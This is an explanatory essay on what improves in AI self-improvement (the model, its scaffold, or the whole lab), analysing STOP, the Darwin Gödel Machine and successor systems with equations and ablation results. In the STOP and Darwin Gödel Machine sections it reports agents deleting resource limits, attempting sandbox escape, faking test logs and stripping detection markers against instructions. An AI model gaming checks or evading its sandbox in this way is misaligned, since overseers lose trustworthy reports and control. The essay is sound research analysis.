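# What Improves Itself in AI Self-Improvement: The Model, the Model with Its Scaffold, or the Whole Lab

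## What could the "self" in AI self-improvement be?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems. Writers usually call the process recursive self-improvement when the better systems help make still better ones. The idea is decades older than any software that could plausibly carry it out, and for most of that time nobody had much need to say exactly what was improving. Now engineers publish working systems under that name, and people looking at the same result disagree about whether anything improved itself. Often one person means the neural network, while another means the software around it or the company that built both.

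Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping, and its programmer gives the bug to an AI coding tool. The tool is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the (usually billions of) numbers that training has set, determine how it responds, and they don't change during the repair. The model can't open a file on its own, so other software sends it the bug report and some standing instructions. The model outputs a request to search the shop's code for "shipping", and the software runs the search and puts the results in the next message. These exchanges continue until the model proposes an edit, which the software applies and tests. This surrounding software is the scaffold, which many writers call a harness. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, and the control code that determines what happens next and when to stop.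 The model and scaffold together make an agent. The lab is the company that trained the model, treated here as one system that includes its staff, models, computing power, data and procedures.

Six months later the tool fixes this sort of bug far more often. One possible reason is that the lab trained new weights. Another is that the scaffold gained a rule that makes the model reproduce a bug before touching any code. A person or the agent could have written that rule, and the weights could be unchanged. Or the lab's engineers may have used the agent to get through their experiments faster, so a better model came out sooner. AI may have helped in all three cases, but the improvement was to the model in the first, the scaffold in the second, and the lab's research process in the third.

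### The agent as a pair

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write the agent at step *t* as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the same split as (W, C). In the survey's scheme, an improvement step starts when the agent runs on some tasks and produces a signal, such as a record of what worked, a critique, or a proposed edit. An update rule then turns the signal into a lasting change. The change has to last, so anything the agent learns while fixing the shipping bug but loses when the session ends leaves θ and Σ unchanged.

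The update can land in either slot:

$$\text{model improvement:}\quad \theta_t \to \theta_{t+1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t$$

$$\text{scaffold improvement:}\quad \Sigma_t \to \Sigma_{t+1}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

Much of the disagreement about self-improving agents is already visible in the second line. People who take the model as the unit, meaning the thing whose earlier and later states they compare, treat the scaffold as fixed background. For them, a loop that leaves θ unchanged has not changed the self, whatever happens to the scores. Those who take the model and scaffold together as the unit see the same loop as a clear case of self-improvement, because the pair at *t* + 1 differs from the pair at *t*. They hold fixed what lies outside the pair, including the tests that score the agent, the machines it runs on, and the people who start the loop. Most agents that rewrite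 their own code also keep θ frozen. The definition of the unit doesn't require this, but retraining is slow and expensive, while a scaffold edit is quick and easy to undo.

When the unit is the lab, both θ and Σ change, and neither includes the researchers or chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws the boundary around a research and development system that may include people, computing infrastructure and evaluation procedures. Inputs from outside the lab must then be held fixed, because otherwise a lab that doubled its staff would appear to have improved itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) holds human labour and training compute constant when working out whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

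Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent that directly implements a change, by editing its own prompts or tools, from one that only induces a change, by generating experience that a separate training procedure then uses. Scaffold edits tend to be direct and weight updates indirect. So in loops that change the weights, which many people would call the real self, a separate optimiser typically makes the change, not the agent.

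### Good's machine builds another machine

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

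In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument step by step. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that. To get an actual sequence of machines, Chalmers has to assume that intelligence can be compared between systems and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. Even then, the argument does not establish how large each step would be. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" on roughly these grounds, since an explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

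In Good's scenario, the first machine designs the second, but no machine changes. In the paper's abstract, Good likewise predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but declines to guess on what principles. The "self" that improves is a line of machines, or perhaps the activity of designing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also interprets Good as describing feedback within technological development, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code. Good's argument leaves open who builds, tests and pays for the designs. Most of the reasoning would still hold if an engineering firm took the machine's place.

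Some later writers had a narrower self in mind. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and plausibly coined it. He applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is stricter still. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward, and it can revise every component, including the part that searches for proofs. The self in that design is a single continuing program. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an early AI that designs "an improved version of itself". This usage is somewhere in between, because calling the successor a version treats it as the same thing even if it shares no code with its designer.

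*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself, and treats "auto-improvement" as an acceptable substitute. This sensibly keeps philosophy of mind out of the discussion. But a process can refer back to itself through a set of weights, a code repository or an entire company, and the structural definition fits all of them equally well, so it doesn't settle which one the "self" is.

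*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes that in work on software agents, "self-improvement" now covers loops that improve something external to the model while the model stays frozen. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that could rewrite any part of itself.

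### How strong the loop is, and what it runs through

In June 2026 Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, collected definitions from more than two dozen publications, starting with Good. Most of the terms had been coined once and never reused (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). "Recursive self-improvement" was one of the few that caught on, but it had no settled meaning. In a later METR note, Cunningham and a colleague found that every use involves some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others, such as Nathan Lambert, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in a piece for Anthropic, require an AI system that develops its own successor fully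 autonomously.

The widest of these uses is hard to defend as a technical term. If a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, Cunningham and colleagues at METR remark, the description could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. The stricter uses are more informative, but they require different things. Progress might accelerate for years with people involved at every step. An AI system might also design its successor without any help, but find each successor harder to design than the last, so that progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues gave up on the term for technical purposes. They look instead at how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs.

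That dispute is about how strong the loop is and how far it runs without people. It leaves open which system is improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2015 scale by Roman Yampolskiy that shows how separate the two questions are. The lowest level is self-modification without improvement, as when a computer virus alters its own code but doesn't get better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns, and the strong kind improves the ability to improve. A model, an agent or a lab could be placed anywhere on this scale. Two people might agree on where "strong" begins and still disagree about whether an agent that rewrites its scaffold is improving itself, because one of them doesn't count the scaffold as part of the self.

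Definitions of AI self-improvement tend to combine the question of what improves with the question of whether it can do so without people. Cunningham's survey quotes two definitions from Clark's newsletter. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI labs goes through a compounding speedup. The prosaic version seems weaker, but it also describes labs rather than an AI system. Someone who accepts the prosaic version and rejects the maximalist one may doubt that AI can do without people, or may think the lab is the right unit, and Clark's labels don't distinguish these positions.

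### Four questions for any claimed loop

It helps to take a claimed loop apart before arguing about what to call it. Several technical papers from autumn 2026 do this in overlapping ways. *Dalek* (2026) breaks the loop into what changes, who evaluates the change and how the result persists. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates generating a change from selecting it and from committing it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds the matter of authorship, since a change may come from the agent, from a separate "teacher", or from both together. Between them they suggest four questions:

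1. What proposes the change?
2. What changes?
3. What judges the change, and can the loop alter the judge?
4. What carries over to the next round?

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear case, a coding agent called ELITE. Its language model stays fixed, and only the scaffold changes. In each round, the system examines the agent's source code, proposes seven improvements and implements each in its own copy of the code. It then combines the compatible ones into a single descendant. The language model decides what to combine, and automatic checks test whether the new program compiles and behaves as an agent must. The system doesn't use scores on coding tasks to judge the changes. The new source code carries over to the next round, along with a short history of earlier modifications.

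On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, the agent's success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. That is a large gain for the pair (θ, Σ), although θ itself did not change. The third question matters here because much of the result depends on a judge that the loop never changes. When the researchers removed the automatic checks, the average over three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%. Another variant used scores on coding tasks to pick the best of the seven copies each round. It did better than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but worse on the two benchmarks it had not practised on. This was a single run, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the common worry that a loop gets good at whatever its judge measures.

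The robotics experiment of Bai and colleagues looks similar on the first three questions but differs on the fourth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote small programs for a simulated two-armed robot, ran them, read the records of what went wrong and revised them. In all 8 controlled comparisons, a session that started from the previous version produced a better program than a rewrite from scratch. The programs improved, but Claude Code's weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing faults stayed the same throughout. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the recursion is over the artefact (the programs) and not the author (Claude Code).

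*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses as its defining test whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. In the shop example, a rule about reproducing bugs before editing would pass if the agent also followed it when working on its own scaffold. The test is fairly weak, because the rule could pass even if it made no difference there or did harm. Duan and colleagues, whose distinction *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts, call it structural recursion when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. They call it effective recursion only when that revision leads to better successors on a comparable budget and under independent assessment. A higher score at fixing other people's bugs doesn't establish either kind of recursion.

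If the self is the whole lab, staff and models propose changes together, and the changes go into weights, scaffolds, training code and data. Benchmarks are used for some of the evaluation, and people do much of the rest. The gains that carry over include a better model for the staff to work with, though Burtsev points out that gains can be lost before then, when an AI-written contribution fails evaluation or never makes it into the successor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* uses "loop closure" for the extent to which a system finds its own tasks, obtains its own feedback and selects and commits its own changes without outside intervention. A researcher who reviews an agent's edit before it takes effect counts as an outside intervention if the self is the agent, but as part of the self if it is the lab.

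## When an agent rewrites its own code, what changes and what stays fixed?

An agent that edits its own scaffold runs inside a setup that people wrote, and systems differ a lot in how much of that setup the agent can change. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, can be written in three equations. Its language model stays fixed while its scaffold rewrites its own code. Two years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine extended the idea from small puzzles to a working coding agent, and its experiments show unusually clearly what the model and the scaffold each contribute.

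### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start from a short program they call an improver. It takes three inputs: a program *s* that somebody wants to make better, a utility *u* that gives any version of *s* a score, and a language model *L*. The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, does very little. It asks *L* for several rewritten versions of *s*, scores each one with *u* and returns the best:

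$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label. The label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even, but a few labels are wrong. The program *s* receives a batch of labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones, and *u* is its accuracy.

To make the improver itself better, the researchers needed a score for improvers. They used the average score of the programs that an improver turns out, over a set *D* of tasks, and called it the meta-utility:

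$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

An improver is also a program, and the meta-utility gives it a score. So the improver can take its own source code as *s* and the meta-utility as *u*:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In the first round, the handwritten improver *I*₀ prompts *L* for better versions of *I*₀'s code. It runs each version on the puzzles and returns the one whose output programs scored best. That version, *I*₁, then does the same to its own code. In the pair notation for an agent, *L* is the model θ and *I* is the scaffold Σ, so every round improves Σ and leaves θ unchanged.

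With GPT-4 as *L*, average performance on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 most often rewrote the improver to use beam search, which keeps a list of the best attempts so far and builds on those. Other versions used genetic algorithms or simulated annealing. An improver produced by four rounds on the parity puzzle beat the handwritten one on all five new tasks, with no further tuning. The gains varied widely. On 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a version of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

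Zelikman and colleagues subtitled their STOP paper "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation", yet they say in the abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays unaltered. They reserve "full" for older theoretical systems that could refine every part of themselves, so the two descriptions are consistent. In STOP, only the code that calls the model rewrites itself. Someone who takes the model as the unit that must improve itself would say that STOP isn't recursive self-improvement at all.

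The unaltered model still strongly affected the outcome. When the researchers ran the same loop with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, a smaller open model, performance got worse from round to round. GPT-3.5 had started ahead, scoring 65% with the handwritten improver against 61% for GPT-4. Its ideas were mostly reasonable, but it implemented them too crudely or incorrectly, and some changes that were harmless in a puzzle program damaged the improver. Only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Since the same starting scaffold and update rule led to improvement with one model and decline with another, it is hard to credit the scaffold alone with improving itself, even though it is the only part that changes.

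The meta-utility measures how well an improver handles puzzles, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at puzzles without getting better at improving itself. They pick improvers by puzzle performance, hoping that the two skills improve together.

A fixed evaluator can still be exploited. The researchers first wrote the limits on model calls into the improver's own prompt, where later versions often deleted them for "simplification". When nothing enforced the limits, versions that ignored them scored higher, so the loop kept those versions. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility, which the loop does not rewrite. In another case, a rewritten program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code computed an accuracy of over 1000%. In a separate check of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4, 0.42% tried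 to run code outside the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the code.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new agent

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil everything after it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a growing archive of agents, any of which can become the starting point for the next. It also replaces the Gödel machine's proofs, which the paper considers impossible in practice, with tests of each finished change.

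A run starts with one coding agent, a Python codebase built around a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another that can only view or overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept this first agent bare so that any improvement would be easy to see. The system then runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The chance of choosing agent *i* is proportional to a weight:

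$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves, and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.047. With nine working children, the stronger agent's weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be picked. The formula therefore favors agents that solve more tasks, but it also raises the chances of those with few children.

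The paper's appendix says that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then decides what to change. It receives the parent's source code, a log of the parent failing at a task, and the hidden tests for that task. Following a prompt that the researchers wrote, it picks one general improvement and writes it up as a bug report. The body of the paper is less specific and describes the parent as analysing its own test logs.

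The parent then receives this report as an ordinary coding job on its own code. During this step the agent runs on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic labelled "new". The edited copy becomes the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged. As in Good's scenario, each agent builds a successor rather than improving itself, although here the successor inherits most of its parent's code.

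Testing comes last, and it happens in stages because running 60 tasks from the main benchmark cost about $350. Each child first attempts ten tasks, mostly to check that it can still edit code. Only 51.3% of the children in the main run could, and the system discarded the rest, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce descendants. Those that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and the strong ones then attempt another 140. The whole run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

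The changes that led to the best agent would be familiar to any programmer. One let the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps a specific piece of text and fails if that text is missing or appears more than once. A third checked the agent's finished work for changes outside the test files. If there were none, it reset the project and made the agent try again, up to three attempts in total. Later versions generated several solutions and used another model call to choose between them.

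The best agent descends from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that each scored lower than their parent. A system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded both.

### What the agent can reach

The parts that the two systems can and cannot edit line up like this:

| Component | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools and workflow | Editable: the improver's search strategy and its use of model calls | Editable: the agent's tools, prompts and control code |
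| Instruction generation (deciding what to change next) | Partly editable: the improver contains its own prompt, but the description of the goal is fixed | Fixed: o1 follows a handwritten prompt |
| Parent selection | Fixed: always the latest improver | Fixed: the weighting formula above |
| Evaluator | Fixed: the meta-utility | Fixed: the benchmark's tests, in stages |

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository separates the parts that change from the parts that stay fixed. The coding agent is in one file and its tools are in a folder, while the outer loop that runs the process has its own file and the code for the two benchmarks is in separate folders. Zhang and colleagues draw the same boundary in their definition of self-improvement, which covers the agent's own code and explicitly excludes the archive and the choice of parents. They mention retraining the model as future work and acknowledge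 that the underlying model limits the system.

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can become a better programmer, but it cannot improve instruction generation, the procedure that tells it what to program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main bottleneck and presents a successor that can edit that procedure too. STOP was in one respect more self-referential than the Darwin Gödel Machine, since the prompt that asks for improvements is part of the code that the loop rewrites.

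Neither system can rewrite its scoring code, but an agent may still be able to alter what that code reads. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that faked a log of passing tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed. The researchers set up a separate run to fix this, with a score based on special markers that helped them detect made-up tool use. The agents could not edit the detection function, but some got a perfect score by removing the markers it depended on, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone.

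In the main experiments, o1, which proposed the changes, could also see the hidden tests used for evaluation, so it could easily have written the answers into an agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The improvements also transferred to other models and tasks, which makes it less likely.

### From 20.0% to 50.0%

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each checked by people to make sure it was solvable. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent of the run solved 50.0%. On the full set of Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%.

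These scores come from models that are several generations old, and current models do far better on tests of this difficulty. SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a reliable benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The differences between conditions are still informative because they come from the same models on the same kinds of task.

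The jump to 50.0% partly reflects how low the starting point was. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a much worse scaffold than was already available for that model and caught up. Doing this without a person writing any of the improvements is an achievement, but it did not surpass what people had already built. The better agents also cost more to run on each task, so some of the gain probably came from using more computation.

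Picking the best of many agents by their scores on particular tasks can also inflate the measured gain. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24.0 points. On the full benchmark, which included tasks that played no part in the search, the gain was 16.5 points, about a third smaller. The SWE-bench result has no comparable check, so its 30-point gain may be inflated in a similar way. The improvements weren't limited to the language used in the search, though. An agent developed in a separate run using only Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one developed on tasks in all of them.

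To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores here are those on the search tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

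The version with a fixed meta agent matters most for the question of what improves itself. It uses the same archive, selection formula and model as the full system, but the original bare agent makes every edit to every agent. In the full system, a parent edits its own code, so an agent with better tools uses them to build its child. The fixed version's agents improve quickly at first, but the gains soon taper off, and it ends 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 10 behind on Polyglot.

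Both versions use the same weights, so the model can't account for the difference. They differ in the scaffold around the model when it writes the next change. Better scaffolds seem to have made the same weights better at producing agents. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote every change. This is evidence that the model and scaffold together got better at improving agents, as well as at fixing other people's bugs.

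With a fixed meta agent, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain didn't require the meta agent to improve. Sakana AI says that this control performs "far worse", which overstates the difference between 39.0% and 50.0%. The comparison was also on unequal budgets, since the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the cut-down runs about $10,000. The full run cost more partly because better agents are more expensive to run and go through more tests. Even so, effective recursion in the strict sense requires better successors on a comparable budget, and this experiment doesn't show that. The researchers checked that the full system's result was repeatable only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

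Removing the archive hurt performance much more than holding the meta agent fixed. The SWE-bench score barely changed from its starting point, and the Polyglot score didn't change at all. Without the archive, each agent replaces the last, and one poor edit makes every later edit harder. So the component whose removal hurt most is one that people designed and no agent can modify. Saying that the agent improved itself requires treating the archive as part of the environment. It would be at least as natural to say that a search procedure containing an agent found a better agent.

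### A new model under the old scaffold

If the pair is what improves, it is tempting to ask how much of the credit belongs to each half. Zhang and colleagues took the first and the best agents from the SWE-bench run, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested both again. Together with the original scores, that gives all four combinations of two models and two scaffolds:

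| | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Effect of the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |
| Effect of the new model | −1.0 | +9.5 | |

The score rises by 39.5 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the scaffold improves first, it adds 30.0 points and the new model then adds 9.5, almost a quarter of the total gain. If the new model comes first, the score falls by 1.0 point and the scaffold then adds 40.5. The model's contribution to the same total gain therefore depends on which change comes first. Someone who tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in the bare agent would have concluded that it was no improvement.

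The two scaffold effects differ by 10.5 points, as do the two model effects. Those points appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are combined, and the data give no basis for assigning them to one or the other. Averaging over the two orders gives the scaffold 35.25 points and the model 4.25. This works as a bookkeeping rule, since the two add up to 39.5, but neither number is the effect of a change that anybody could make.

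However, the four scores don't all rest on the same tasks. The researchers tested both agents on 200 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't report how many tasks they used for the starting agent's 20.0%, but under the staging rule, testing would have stopped at 60 for an agent that weak. Those 60 tasks come from two software projects, and the other 140 include tasks from a third. The drop of 1.0 point is therefore meaningless, and even the 10.5 points are uncertain, with a standard error between 6 and 8 points if every task counts as an independent trial.

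The researchers also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on the same 200 tasks used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 23.0% with the starting scaffold and 33.0% with the evolved one. The evolved scaffold therefore added 10.0 points for o3-mini, compared with 40.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference far too large to be noise. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet loses 4.0 points with the starting scaffold but gains 26.5 with the evolved one. The order of all three models also reverses. With the starting scaffold, o3-mini is first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last, though the gaps are small, while with the evolved scaffold Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first by a wide margin and o3-mini is last.

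On Polyglot the pieces interact in the opposite direction. The search there tested its agents with o3-mini, and the researchers later swapped in the two Claude models on the full benchmark:

| | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Effect of the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | +16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | +1.2 |

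On Polyglot, a better model and a better scaffold largely substitute for each other. With the bare scaffold, switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds 17.8 points, slightly more than the entire search gained for o3-mini. With the evolved scaffold, the same switch adds only 2.6. Perhaps the search mostly repaired weaknesses that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the model swaps that the improvements generalise across models. Every swap showed a gain, and the SWE-bench results support this conclusion well, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point are weak evidence for it.

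It is also less clear what "self" means in the Polyglot run, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents while they edited their own code and o3-mini powered them while they took the tests. The evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 1.3. The design relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at editing itself, but in this run the score came from a different model than the one doing the editing. The baseline with a fixed meta agent nevertheless finished 10 points behind on the search tasks. Either the evolved scaffold made Claude better at editing agents in a way that its Polyglot score doesn't measure, or the baseline had an unlucky run.

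## Can the part that makes the improvements get better while the model stays frozen?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is based on the assumption that a better programmer will also write better successors. But solving tasks and improving agents are different skills, and only gains in the second make a loop recursive. Suppose the online shop's bug-fixing tool gets one new rule a week from a separate program that never changes. The tool may improve for a long time as the rules accumulate, but the program doesn't get any better at writing them. Now suppose the tool writes its own rules and changes itself to keep a record of which ones helped. That change doesn't fix any bugs, but it could make every later rule better.

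In the pair notation, the scaffold Σ now has two parts: one that does tasks, and a meta agent *M* that writes the changes. With a fixed meta agent, every new scaffold comes from the original *M*:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = M_0(\Sigma_t)$$

With an editable one, it comes from whatever *M* has become:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = M_t(\Sigma_t), \qquad M_t \subset \Sigma_t$$

The model θ does the reasoning in both cases and never changes. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) makes the same distinction, and describes systems with a fixed improvement process as self-improving but not recursively self-improving.

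Telling which loop is running requires the test for effective recursion, which compares the successors that the old and new meta agents produce on the same budget. A rising task score isn't enough. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes similar comparisons for robots, measuring both how effective the later updates are and what resources they use.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well a coding agent's score predicts the scores of its descendants. They used family trees of agents from two existing systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score correlated with its best descendant's score at 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were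 0.383 and 0.274. Squaring these figures shows that an agent's score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of agent *a* is the score they would expect from the best member of its clade at the end of the search:

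$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here *C(a)* is the clade and *U* is the share of tasks that an agent solves. (This form assumes that the search correctly identifies the best agent at the end.) Nobody can know the value while the search is still running, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling every test that any member of the clade has taken so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests taken by the clade}}$$

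Take two invented agents, A and B. Each has two children, and all six agents have attempted 60 tasks:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (41.7%) |
| B | 24 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 87 of 180 (48.3%) |

A is the better agent, but its children are getting worse while B's are getting better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives A a weight of 0.167 and B 0.090, so A is almost twice as likely to become the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred close to its clade's pass rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. If A and B were the only candidates, it would choose B about nine times in ten, and more often late in the run, when the method makes the draws less random.

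The estimate is an average, but the quantity it estimates is a maximum. Wang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by testing the better-performing agents more, which pulls the average towards the best members of the clade. They also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof relies on some generous assumptions, such as that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs takes no resources.

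The clade estimate predicted the best descendant better than an agent's own score did. The first number in each cell weights agents by how many tests lie behind the prediction, and the number in brackets is unweighted:

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.274 (0.274) |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.383 (0.357) |
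| Clade estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 (0.512) | 0.626 (0.873) |

To avoid circularity, the researchers left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The comparison still isn't quite even, because each method's figure appears to come from the tree that method grew. On SWE-bench Verified, the unweighted lead over SICA is also fairly small.

The three systems then started from the same agent and had 800 task evaluations each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA 50.0% before it got stuck on repeated errors. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, and SICA 25.4%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's 3.4-point lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is a difference of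 two tasks, so I would not rely on it.

The saving in computing time is larger, at 517 CPU-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from running many steps in parallel rather than from the clade measure. The scores are dated, since *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites 78.3% and 93.3% on these benchmarks for a later system with a newer model.

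A high CMP doesn't mean that an agent is a good improver. B's children might do well because B writes good changes, or because B's code is easy to build on. CMP combines the two, which is fine for choosing parents but doesn't isolate the meta agent's skill. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also chooses parents with a formula that people wrote. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) makes a related complaint that most of the field's progress has gone into storing and selecting agents, and very little into how an agent edits itself.

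### Putting the meta agent inside the program

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues make the meta agent editable. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The system drops the handwritten prompt that guided what the Darwin Gödel Machine improved. The first meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left. The system keeps the archive and uses much the same formula to select parents.

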